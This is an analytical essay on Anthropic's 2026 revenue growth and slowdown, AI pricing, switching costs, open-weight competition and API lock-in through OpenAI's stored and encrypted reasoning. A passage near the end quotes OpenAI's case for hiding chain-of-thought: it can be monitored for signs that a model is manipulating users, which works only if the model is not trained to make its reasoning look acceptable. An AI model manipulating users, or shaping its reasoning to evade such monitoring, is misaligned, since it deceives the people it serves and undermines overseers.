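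New products account for some of the growth. More than half of Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer service, Claude Platform, and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic客户净收入留存率达到900% 企业客户持续扩大Claude使用规模* (2026).

Existing customers also account for only part of revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. Even if every customer paying then had increased its spending ninefold, they would have supplied $12.4 billion a year later, or 73% of revenue. At least a quarter of revenue therefore came from customers who joined during that year.

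Retention is also slow to show a slowdown, because it compares customers' spending with what they spent a year earlier. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing today, it would still be 8.3 times its year-earlier level in the last quarter of 2026 and 3.6 times in the first quarter of 2027. Retention would likewise stay in the hundreds of per cent for months after customers stopped spending more.

### Price and volume in the third quarter

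Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, from $11.555 billion to $16.956 billion. Without the roughly $600 million of price cuts and discounts that Nolan reports, revenue would have been about $17.56 billion and growth 52%. Greater usage therefore added about $6 billion, and lower prices reduced that gain by a tenth.

The calculation assumes that customers would have bought just as much at the old prices. Some would have bought less, so growth without the price cuts would probably have been below 52%.

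The $600 million may also understate how much cheaper the work became. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5 and about 40% less per task, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), an article from a software-industry publisher that also runs an investment fund. That implies Opus 5.5 uses about a quarter fewer tokens per task. Anthropic's accounts would probably show that saving as lower usage, not as a price cut.

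### Why growth slowed

The third quarter was the first since at least the start of 2025 in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before.

| Quarter | Revenue | Added since previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | $0.41 billion | 109% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | $0.60 billion | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | $0.66 billion | 48% |
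| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $2.69 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.82 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% |

If customers' spending depends on having the best model, growth should weaken when a developer's releases disappoint or a rival catches up. Mowshowitz believes this happened. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some customers objected to Fable's data-retention terms, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

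OpenAI's results support this explanation. Its sales to businesses doubled in the same quarter, growing by at least $2.5 billion. That is more than the additional $1.4 billion Anthropic would have needed to match the amount it added in the second quarter. OpenAI also gained business customers faster in September, when the share of companies on Ramp that paid OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points to 40.6%, while Anthropic's share rose by 0.25 points to 43.8%.

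OpenAI doesn't publish its net revenue retention, so outsiders can't tell how much of its growth came from existing customers. It relied on lower prices as well as better models. It cut its API prices aggressively, according to Sacra, and offered discounts to Anthropic's customers, according to SemiAnalysis.

Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices for the best models. The $600 million that Anthropic lost to lower prices is about 40% of the $1.4 billion gap, or less if price cuts also held back the second quarter. This explanation overlaps with the one about rivals, since competition is one reason developers cut prices.

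Anthropic also cut off some customers in August and September for breaking its rules. They supplied about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months. According to Armstrong, most were AI labs distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its output. If they had supplied 6% of revenue and left halfway through the quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $500 million in revenue that quarter.

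Lower prices and the customers lost to enforcement could explain about three-quarters of the gap. But the gap understates the shortfall for a company that had been growing so fast. If revenue had grown at half the second quarter's rate, it would have reached $19.9 billion in the third quarter, nearly $3 billion more than it did. Lower prices and enforcement could explain only a little more than a third of that difference.

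The summer holidays explain less of the $1.4 billion gap. SaaStr calculates that the gap is about 8% of the quarter's revenue, while the previous Christmas dip was only about 3% of a quarter's revenue. Anthropic also added more revenue in the summer of 2025 than in the spring, as the table shows, and OpenAI's business sales doubled during the summer of 2026.

Williams suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. That would be serious, because the top 1% of companies on Ramp account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The median company in that group spent $9,568 per employee on AI in September, compared with $15.70 for the median company overall. The top group's median peaked at $9,873 in July, fell 13% in August and had not fully recovered by September.

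This looks more like a pause than a limit. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the top group's spending rose again in October. Spending per employee among the top 10% of companies rose 10% in September. Ramp warns that its estimate for the top 1% is volatile because the group is small, and Ramp's customers include an unusual number of startups and technology companies.

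Anthropic's figures also suggest that growth spread beyond its largest accounts. Its five biggest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Analysts at SemiAnalysis see much more room for growth, because Anthropic's revenue from its Fortune 500 customers averages less than 0.1% of those companies' costs. But a small share doesn't mean these companies want to spend more.

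The strongest sign that model quality matters is Anthropic's apparent recovery in October, after the quarter ended. SaaStr estimates that Anthropic grew by only 3% to 4% a month in August and September, which would have raised its annualized revenue from $65 billion at the end of July to about $70 billion at the end of September. Sacra estimates $80 billion at the end of October, which implies growth of about 15% in a month. Armstrong credits Opus 5.5 with at least part of the recovery, while SaaStr lists the same model's lower cost per task among the causes of the slowdown. Both could be right if customers saved money on existing work immediately but took a few weeks to find more work for the model.

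The October figures are weak evidence on their own, because they cover one month and rely on two outside estimates. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% that month. If Anthropic really grew by 15%, much of the increase must have come from rivals or from companies that Ramp does not cover.

### Buyers who resist rising bills

Much of the evidence that buyers resist higher bills comes from surveys and anecdotes. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that the value of their AI investments "didn't arrive". Of those companies, 40% reported cost savings below 10%. Savings that small can still cover the cost of AI. A company with annual costs of $100 million that saves 5% can spend up to $5 million a year on AI without losing money. The survey is therefore stronger evidence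 that companies are disappointed than that they will cut spending.

Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

Customers sometimes spend more than they intended, which raises net revenue retention until they notice and set a limit. An AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. If this second-hand account is true, the accidental spending equaled about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter.

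Customers who resist higher spending often choose a cheaper model. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, told Axios that some open-weight models are as good as closed ones "without the price tag". *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) describes cheaper models as one of the forces pulling company spending down, and as a threat to the growth of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer that finds a cheaper model good enough benefits from progress in AI while paying less to the developer it already uses.

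May Habib, chief executive of Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, predicted that developers would raise prices after listing on the stock market "because they have to". But Anthropic cut prices in the autumn of 2026, just before its planned share offering. The company warns investors that its revenue growth will slow, possibly significantly, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

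## How far rivals and switching costs set the price

Whether developers can raise prices, as Habib predicts, depends on what their customers could get elsewhere and what it would cost them to move.

### The most a customer will pay to stay

Suppose a company uses one provider's model and could move to a rival's. Four monthly amounts matter:

- *V*, what the provider's model is worth to the company
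- *R*, what the rival's model is worth to it
- *q*, the rival's price
- *s*, the switching cost, spread over the months in which the company expects to benefit from moving

At a price of *P*, the company gains *V* − *P* by staying and *R* − *q* − *s* by moving. It stays if staying gains it at least as much, which means that

*P* ≤ *q* + (*V* − *R*) + *s*

So the provider can charge the sum of the rival's price, the extra value of its own model, and the monthly switching cost. It can never charge more than *V*, because above that price the company would do better without any model.

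Suppose a company gets $120,000 a month of value from its provider's model and would get $100,000 from a rival's, which costs $40,000 a month. Switching would cost $50,000 once, or $5,000 a month spread over ten months. The provider can charge up to $65,000 a month before the company would do better by switching. If the rival then releases a model worth $130,000 a month at the same price, that limit falls to $35,000.

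| Situation | Rival's price | Extra value of provider's model | Monthly switching cost | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider has the better model | $40,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 |
| Rival has the better model | $40,000 | −$10,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Rival has the better model, but moving is expensive | $40,000 | −$10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

When switching costs little, the rival's release cuts the price limit by almost half. If switching cost $30,000 a month, the provider could charge $60,000 for the worse model, nearly as much as for the better one. Lock-in can therefore keep the price high even without a lead. The company uses the same model in the last two rows, but it keeps $85,000 of value a month when switching costs little and only $60,000 when switching costs $30,000.

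A rival can also cut its price. If serving the company costs the rival $20,000 a month, it can charge as little as that to win the account, and the provider's original limit falls from $65,000 to $45,000. The rival can instead offer to pay for the move. OpenAI's discounts for Anthropic's customers had much the same effect.

Providers rarely know these amounts for each customer, and most customers pay a published price. Some would have paid more, and others find the price too high and leave. A provider can try to charge each customer close to the most that customer would pay only in negotiated contracts.

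### Why firms discount to win customers

If customers will pay extra once they are tied to a provider, providers should compete hard to sign them up. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, asks how well this early competition makes up for the weaker competition that follows.

In the simplest case, the customer's early discount fully makes up for the higher price it pays later. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe two identical firms that compete for one customer over two periods. Neither firm can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second. Suppose each period is a year, serving the customer costs either firm $300,000 a year, and changing firms costs the customer $50,000.

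In the second year, the rival cannot profitably charge less than $300,000, so the customer's current provider can charge almost $350,000. The customer is then worth $50,000 to its provider. Both firms know this in the first year, so each will accept a loss of up to $50,000 to win the account, and competition pushes the first-year price down to $250,000.

| | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
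| No switching cost | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Switching cost of $50,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 |

The customer pays $600,000 either way, and the winning firm makes no profit over the two years. Its high second-year price only recovers the discount it gave in the first. Someone who saw only the second year would think lock-in had made the firm richer. This result holds even if the customer does not plan ahead, because the firms compete away the future profit.

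The result holds only if the customer buys the same amount whatever the price. In practice, low prices followed by high ones lead people to buy too much at first and too little later. In Klemperer's example of a cheap printer with expensive ink, the buyer chooses a better printer than necessary and then prints too little. A company that pays by the token could likewise build a product around a discounted model and then have to ration its use when the discount ends.

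Discounts can also attract customers who leave as soon as the price rises, so firms may spend on advertising instead. That uses up their future profit without compensating the customers who will later pay the higher prices. Farrell and Klemperer add that a firm can also take advantage of customers by lowering quality, which a contract that fixes only the price does not prevent. For example, an AI provider could keep its token price but tighten its usage limits.

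Klemperer reports that in most models with more realistic assumptions, switching costs raise profits. Firms concentrate on their own customers and do not compete very hard for each other's. A firm that fails to win a customer today can still expect to make money later, so it does not discount by the full value of the account. Buyers who expect to be tied to a provider also care about its future prices, so today's discount attracts them less. But Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets and only a few supporting laboratory experiments.

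Developers heavily subsidise personal subscriptions, which fits the pattern of early discounts. But they may not expect to charge the same people more later. They might be subsidising subscriptions to stop rivals from gaining users or to sell advertising.

The prices of models sold through APIs fit the pattern less well because new and existing customers usually pay the same rates. Klemperer explains that a firm charging everyone the same price has to compromise between a high price for customers who are unlikely to leave and a low one to attract new customers. Firms with many existing customers tend to charge more, so smaller firms can undercut them. The AI market is growing fast enough that a high price would lose a developer significant revenue from new customers. At least a quarter of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from customers who had joined within the past year.

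### When switching costs lower prices

Some economists dispute that switching costs usually raise prices. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, built a model in which customers tend to stay with the brand they bought last but sometimes leave because their tastes vary from one purchase to the next. As switching costs grew from zero, the average price fell at first and rose only when the costs became large. In one simulation, the customer stayed loyal 77% of the time and still paid less on average than with no switching costs.

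The price fell because the rival cut its price to win a customer who would probably then stay, and the customer's current firm had to respond. When the researchers made the firms ignore future profits, switching costs always raised prices.

Dubé and colleagues used shoppers' purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine to find out whether real switching costs were small enough for this to matter. They estimated switching costs at 15% to 60% of the product's price. In their simulations, switching costs of that size made prices lower than they would be with no switching costs, by as much as 18% in the 2009 published version.

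Groceries are a loose guide to AI contracts. Shoppers' switching costs are mostly habit, and a shopper who regrets changing margarine can change back the next week, while a business may have to rebuild software to switch. The $30,000 switching cost in the monthly example is 75% of the rival's price, above the range that Dubé and colleagues estimated.

In the researchers' simulations, prices began to rise at lower switching costs when the products were more alike. If AI models become interchangeable, lock-in is therefore more likely to raise prices.

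Even then, the increase may be modest. In the model, when the products are identical, the current firm can charge at most its costs plus the interest on the switching cost. If switching costs $50,000 and the interest rate is 1% a month, that interest is $500 a month. A rival that expected to keep the customer indefinitely could cover the whole $50,000 and earn it back by charging $500 a month above its own costs. AI developers can't count on keeping customers that long, so they would probably offer less, and the current provider could charge more than $500 a month extra.

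Rhodes (2013) derived a condition for whether switching costs raise or lower prices in the long run, and found that they are more likely to raise them in the short run. The theory as a whole suggests that AI prices can fall in a fast-growing market even when customers are moderately locked in, as in the autumn of 2026. It also suggests that a developer has more reason to raise prices when new customers become scarce, because it then loses less by charging existing ones more.

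### How long a lead lasts

The extra value of a provider's model, *V* − *R*, now seldom lasts long. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Using the same data, the technology news site The Decoder reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that a model typically stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

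These leads are for individual models, and a developer can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own best model. The model that leads a general index may also not be the best one for a particular customer's work. A law firm, for example, may prefer the third-ranked model because it handles contracts better.

The leads have also become smaller. Among models on sale in late April 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 at 158 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 156. The range of uncertainty around each score was about ten points, too wide to rank the three reliably. For many customers, the best model from each developer was worth about the same.

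When models perform equally well, any remaining difference in price has to come from switching costs or from what particular customers prefer. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored within a point of each other on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but GPT-5.5 cost 28% less to run, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026). Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, and by October it had cut the price of Opus. The gap may therefore have been close to the most its customers would accept, though costs on a benchmark can differ from costs on customers' own work.

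When leads are short, a customer can expect a rival to offer something better soon, which weakens its provider's hold. But the customer also has less time to recover the cost of moving, which strengthens that hold. Spread over ten months, the $50,000 move in the monthly example costs $5,000 a month. Spread over seven weeks, it costs about $31,000 a month, so the provider with the worse model could charge $61,000 instead of $35,000.

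This calculation assumes that the benefit of moving ends when the lead changes, so it understates the benefit if the new provider keeps pace with its rivals. It also matters whether the customer would incur the same costs again to move back. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish between learning costs, which a customer incurs once for each provider, and transaction costs, which it incurs every time it moves. A company that has adapted its software to two providers has already incurred most of the learning costs for both, so moving between them can be worthwhile even when the lead is short.

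### The falling price of a given capability

The rival's price, *q*, falls quickly if the customer's needs stay the same. Tunguz says the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls about tenfold a year, citing a study he credits to Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. The study covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Tunguz invests in startups, which gain from cheaper models.

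A price that falls tenfold in a year falls about 17% a month. It drops by 27% over seven weeks, the length of a typical lead, and by more than half over four months.

Prices fall much less for customers who always buy the best model. The price of an hour of coding with Anthropic's best model fell 47%, from $1.88 in August 2025 to $1.00 in late November 2026. If the price of the work that Opus 4.1 could do in August 2025 had fallen tenfold a year, it would have dropped 94%, to about 11 cents an hour. On that assumption, the other 89 cents of the $1.00 pays for the improvement since then.

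In the monthly example, suppose that neither the provider nor the rival improves its model, but the rival's price falls from $40,000 to $4,000 in a year. The provider's limit then falls from $65,000 to $29,000. The provider's better model and the switching cost still add $25,000, which is now most of the limit. A provider in this position has to improve its model, make leaving harder or accept much less money.

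Many users already accept less capable models to save money. According to Tunguz, models below the state of the art handled 84% of tokens in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models through one account. The six models that handled most of the traffic had about 77% of the performance of the best ones at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so its users are probably more sensitive to price than most large companies. A model with 77% of the top score may do routine work well but fail at the hardest tasks, where Tunguz notes that the best models still win.

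### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models put the most persistent pressure on the price of older capabilities, and how soon they do so depends on how far they lag behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time between the release of the first closed model on sale that matched an open model's score and the date the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

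| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag is shortest on the day of release and then grows until another open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. By then Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points against Kimi's 337. Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. That would make the technical gap longer, but only models on sale matter for prices.

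Other estimates are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, estimated when Moonshot announced the model that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to about 3–5 months.

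*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will perform on a company's own documents. A customer whose work is unusual may therefore have to wait longer for an adequate open-weight model than Raschka's figures suggest.

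### Why hosting costs cap the price of older capabilities

A closed rival can raise its price or withdraw its model, but several hosts can compete to sell the same open-weight model. A host pays for chips, electricity, staff and idle capacity, but it does not have to recover the cost of training the model. If one host charges much more than its costs, another can offer the same model for less, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of hosting.

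Suppose that, in the monthly example, hosts offer an open-weight model worth $100,000 to the company for $15,000 a month. The provider's best model is still worth $120,000. The most the provider can charge is now $40,000, which is the sum of the $15,000 hosting price, the $20,000 in extra value from its better model, and the $5,000 switching cost. The closed rival's $40,000 price no longer affects this limit because the open-weight model is a better deal for the company.

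Suppose the provider also sells an older model, worth the same $100,000 as the open-weight one. The provider can charge no more than $20,000 for it, which is the hosting cost plus the switching cost. The provider can earn a premium only on its new model, because nobody else offers the same capability.

Prices in the autumn of 2026 are consistent with this. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Willison. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost the same. An hour of coding costs 25 cents on any of the three, compared with $1.25 on Fable 5.1, whose score Kimi had matched. Kimi ranked slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, but behind Opus 5.5, which costs 50 cents an hour.

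But identical prices don't show who was following whom. Moonshot may have matched its price to the closed developers' mid-range models, in which case those developers were limiting what Moonshot could charge. The $2 and $10 are also Moonshot's prices for its own service, not the cost of hosting, and independent hosts may be able to charge less.

The ceiling does not apply to all work. Mozilla estimates that closed and open-weight models can both handle tasks that would take a skilled person less than eight hours, and that closed models have an advantage on tasks of eight to 12 hours until open-weight models catch up about four months later. In the underlying measure, a model can handle a task if it succeeds half the time, so customers that need reliable results may prefer closed models for shorter tasks too.

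Open-weight licences can weaken the price ceiling by restricting who may host a model or what customers may do with it. Epoch AI lists several open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4, as having restricted terms. A closed developer may also have lower serving costs than the hosts because it runs far more requests on the same equipment. It can then sell an older model at the ceiling price and still profit, though less than when the model was new.

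Whether a developer recovers the cost of a closed model depends more on how soon an open-weight model matches that particular model than on the average lag. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched GPT-5's score in April, eight months after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 would have needed about ten months of its 2025 gross profit to pay for its development. Even if OpenAI had kept GPT-5 as its leading model, anyone could have hosted an equally capable one about two months before GPT-5 had earned back its cost.

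## What makes it costly to change AI provider

A cheaper or better model elsewhere saves a company money only if the company can move its work there. Moving is easy for someone who types questions into a chat window, but harder for a company that has built an AI agent into its operations, because the agent depends on much more than the model.

Suppose the property manager turns its lease checker into an agent. For each new lease, the agent looks up the tenant in the company's database, checks local rent law, drafts changes and sends them to a lawyer for approval. Over weeks of negotiation, it tracks what each side has agreed to. The company has run the agent on an OpenAI model for a year and now wants to switch to a rival's model.

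### Prompts, tests and fine-tuned versions

The company can copy its prompts to any provider, but their wording reflects a year of corrections to one model's mistakes. A different model will make different mistakes, and the company can find them only by testing. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make customers responsible for judging whether the output suits their purposes.

Most of the cost of testing is people's time. Running 500 old leases through a new model at 59 cents each costs about $300. If a lawyer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each answer, checking costs $25,000, half of the $50,000 the company expected to spend on the whole move. A company that saved its lawyers' earlier verdicts can have them check only the leases where the new model's answer differs from the verdict. If one answer in five differs, checking costs $5,000.

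Customers who stay with a provider also do some of the work of switching, because they have to test each new model and can't keep using an old one after it is retired. A customer is therefore tied to its provider by how much more work it takes to move to a rival than to upgrade.

A customer can't take a fine-tuned version of a closed model to another provider, because the developer keeps the weights. The customer can reuse its training examples to fine-tune another model, but then has to test that model. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model, it can keep the resulting weights and move them to another host.

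### Tools, security approval and staff habits

The agent reaches the company's database through a tool connection, made up of a description of what the model may request and code that carries out the request. The format of these descriptions differs between providers, and even between OpenAI's own interfaces. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains how to move from its older interface, Chat Completions, to Responses, which OpenAI recommends for all new projects. To make this move, programmers have to change how they describe tools, read the model's tool requests, and carry a conversation from one step to the next.

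Responses also offers tools that run on OpenAI's servers, including web search, search of the customer's own files and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. The model can use several of them in one request. Customers don't have to build these tools themselves, but those that rely on them must find substitutes when they leave. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents supplies more of the system. According to Sacra, it provides the place where the agent runs and the loop that decides when to call the model again.

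Security staff have to approve the move too. They need to know where the data goes and how long the provider keeps it before a model reads tenants' records. OpenAI stores each response for 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and a new provider may have different rules. Some large companies approve each model separately, as Nanos of SemiAnalysis observed, so approval can also delay an upgrade to a new model from the same provider.

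Employees also get used to a particular model. Lawyers who review the agent's drafts learn where it tends to go wrong and check those places first, and a new model makes that knowledge less useful. Collab365 Spaces' *AI vendors can build lock-in above the model layer* lists user habits, along with work history and custom instructions, among what becomes expensive to undo, but it gives no figures. If 40 employees each lost five hours adjusting, at $50 an hour, the company would lose $10,000.

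### How OpenAI stores a conversation

A model keeps no record of earlier requests, so at the tenth step of a negotiation, an agent's model needs the first nine steps again. With Chat Completions, the customer's software stores the transcript and sends all of it with every request. The transcript is readable text, so the customer could send it to any provider.

The transcript leaves out the model's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to customers. If the model considered three readings of a clause at step three and rejected two, the transcript contains only the conclusion. With Chat Completions, the model may have to work through the clause again at step four, and the customer pays for the repeated reasoning.

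Responses lets reasoning survive from one step to the next. It returns a list of separate items, such as messages, requests to use tools, and reasoning. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes several ways to carry these items forward:

- OpenAI can store them. The software sends only the new message and the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI retrieves the rest.
- The customer can store them. OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request.
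- OpenAI can keep a lasting conversation with its own ID, which the software can return to in later sessions or from other devices. The 30-day limit does not apply.

OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens at every step, even when it stores them. If each of ten steps adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 275,000 tokens in total. That costs $2.20 at Astra's ordinary rate, or about 49 cents plus storage if OpenAI reuses a cached copy. Sending the finished 50,000-token transcript to a rival with the same prices would cost 40 cents, so the cost of rereading it is no obstacle to switching.

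Long conversations are harder to move to another provider. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one request, so OpenAI offers compaction, which condenses a conversation once it passes a size the customer chooses. The result is an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as opaque, that carries the important facts and reasoning in fewer tokens. OpenAI tells programmers they can then make requests smaller by leaving out earlier items. A company that also deletes its own copies of those items may be left with a record of the conversation that only OpenAI can read.

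### What the stored reasoning is worth

OpenAI measured the benefit on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. This harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the message history became too long.

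With that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model scored 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It also wrote a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move.

OpenAI sells the interface it tested, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on non-public games. One carries forward only the readable notes the model writes, while the other keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

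| GPT-6 Astra | Readable notes only | Hidden reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score at low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Other benchmarks show much smaller gains. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 5% better with Responses than with Chat Completions on TAUBench, which tests agents that use tools to help customers. OpenAI's migration guide reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Those results involve older models, but the kind of work probably matters too. In a long game, each move depends on what the player learned from earlier ones. A lease check that takes a single request has no earlier reasoning to lose, and a long negotiation falls somewhere in between.

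Anthropic and Google have their own ways of carrying reasoning forward, so a customer that moves to either one loses the hidden reasoning only for work in progress. It can avoid that loss by letting open negotiations finish with the old provider. The more lasting cost is rebuilding the software around the new provider's system.

### Mozilla's criticism and OpenAI's reasons

Mozilla AI criticises this design in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*. A customer can save the encrypted reasoning and send it back to OpenAI, but cannot read it or convert it for another model. A written summary carries over the conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Anthropic and Google also encrypt the reasoning they return. Mozilla AI builds Otari, an open-source tool for companies that want to control this part of their systems, so it benefits if customers share its concern.

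The article also argues that developers train their models to work with their own harnesses, so a high benchmark score reflects both the model and the provider's infrastructure. A customer that wants the same performance elsewhere may have to redesign much of its software. François Chollet of ARC Prize accepts general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, which gives customers a rough idea of how much a model depends on its provider's system.

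Mozilla AI complains that customers can't easily inspect, correct or export individual facts that a provider has stored in memory. This applies fully to compacted conversations, but less to the visible part of a conversation in Responses, because customers can retrieve stored responses or keep their own copies.

OpenAI gives several reasons for hiding its models' reasoning. Coffey and Mital, who work there, write that raw reasoning may include false statements and harmful content that would not appear in the final answer. They also quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argues that the company may want to monitor a model's reasoning for signs that it is manipulating a user. He says this works only if the model is not trained to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI does not want to show users reasoning without that training.

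Coffey and Mital also mention "competitive risks". They do not explain the phrase, but a rival that could read the reasoning could train its own models on it, much as the customers that Anthropic cut off had done with Claude's output.

Customers can't pass the reasoning to a rival unless OpenAI reveals it, whatever the company's motive for hiding it. Goedecke, a software developer, argues that this secrecy is the real reason for Responses, because if customers could see the reasoning, they could send it back as part of an ordinary transcript. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that programs running the company's open-weight models can return the raw reasoning and accept it back on the next turn.

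Mital has replied to critics that customers do not have to store anything with OpenAI. They can ask for the encrypted items and keep them on their own computers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI leader admits way too much confusion about Responses API*. That addresses a privacy concern, but customers still can't use those items with another provider.

### What contracts add

Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with limited or no notice. According to Kahn, the company is trying to change this by offering large customers lower token prices in return for non-cancellable, multi-year deals with a minimum commitment.

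Suppose the property manager would spend $147,000 a year on its agent at list prices. It signs a two-year contract with a 10% discount and a $120,000 annual minimum, so it pays $132,300 a year. After the first year, a rival offers equal quality for $117,600. If the property manager leaves, it pays the rival $117,600 and still owes its old provider $120,000. The rival would have to charge less than $12,300 to make leaving worthwhile, even if the move cost nothing. The property manager can instead move only the work above its minimum, which is a small part of the total.

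Anthropic's contracted future revenue rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June 2026 to $13.8 billion at the end of September. This figure combines customers' prepayments with amounts they can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). It falls as customers use what they bought, so they must have signed more than $3 billion of new commitments during the quarter.

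Between the end of June and the end of September, Anthropic's contracted revenue grew by 28%, while its quarterly revenue grew by 47%. Contracted revenue therefore fell from 93% of the previous three months' revenue to 81%. Anthropic was signing more commitments, but the business that customers could take elsewhere was growing faster.

Investors have reason to want customers tied more closely to AI providers. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes of PitchBook told Lauricella that Anthropic needs to create switching costs by "becoming embedded in how those customers operate", which he considers as important as having a good model. Becoming embedded would also make the technical parts of a move more expensive, with or without a long contract.

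### What makes moving easier

Several providers accept requests in similar formats, so a programmer can sometimes change provider by editing an address and a model name. But a shared format doesn't let one provider's model read what another provider's model has stored. xAI, which makes Grok, returns compacted conversations in a format compatible with OpenAI's, but its *Advanced API Usage* guide shows that the part containing the conversation is still an opaque block.

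Routing services such as OpenRouter make switching easier still, but they work best when each request contains everything the model needs. Vercel's AI Gateway forwards compaction requests to OpenAI and returns the result unchanged. TrueFoundry, which offers a similar gateway, supports compaction only with OpenAI. A customer that uses either service for a long-running agent can still depend on OpenAI for the agent's history.

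Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to offer data and tools to AI systems, makes tool connections easier to move between providers. OpenAI's Responses API supports it too. If the property manager connects its database through a program that follows this standard, called an MCP server, the rival's model can use the same server. The company still has to supply new credentials and check that the new model uses the tools correctly.

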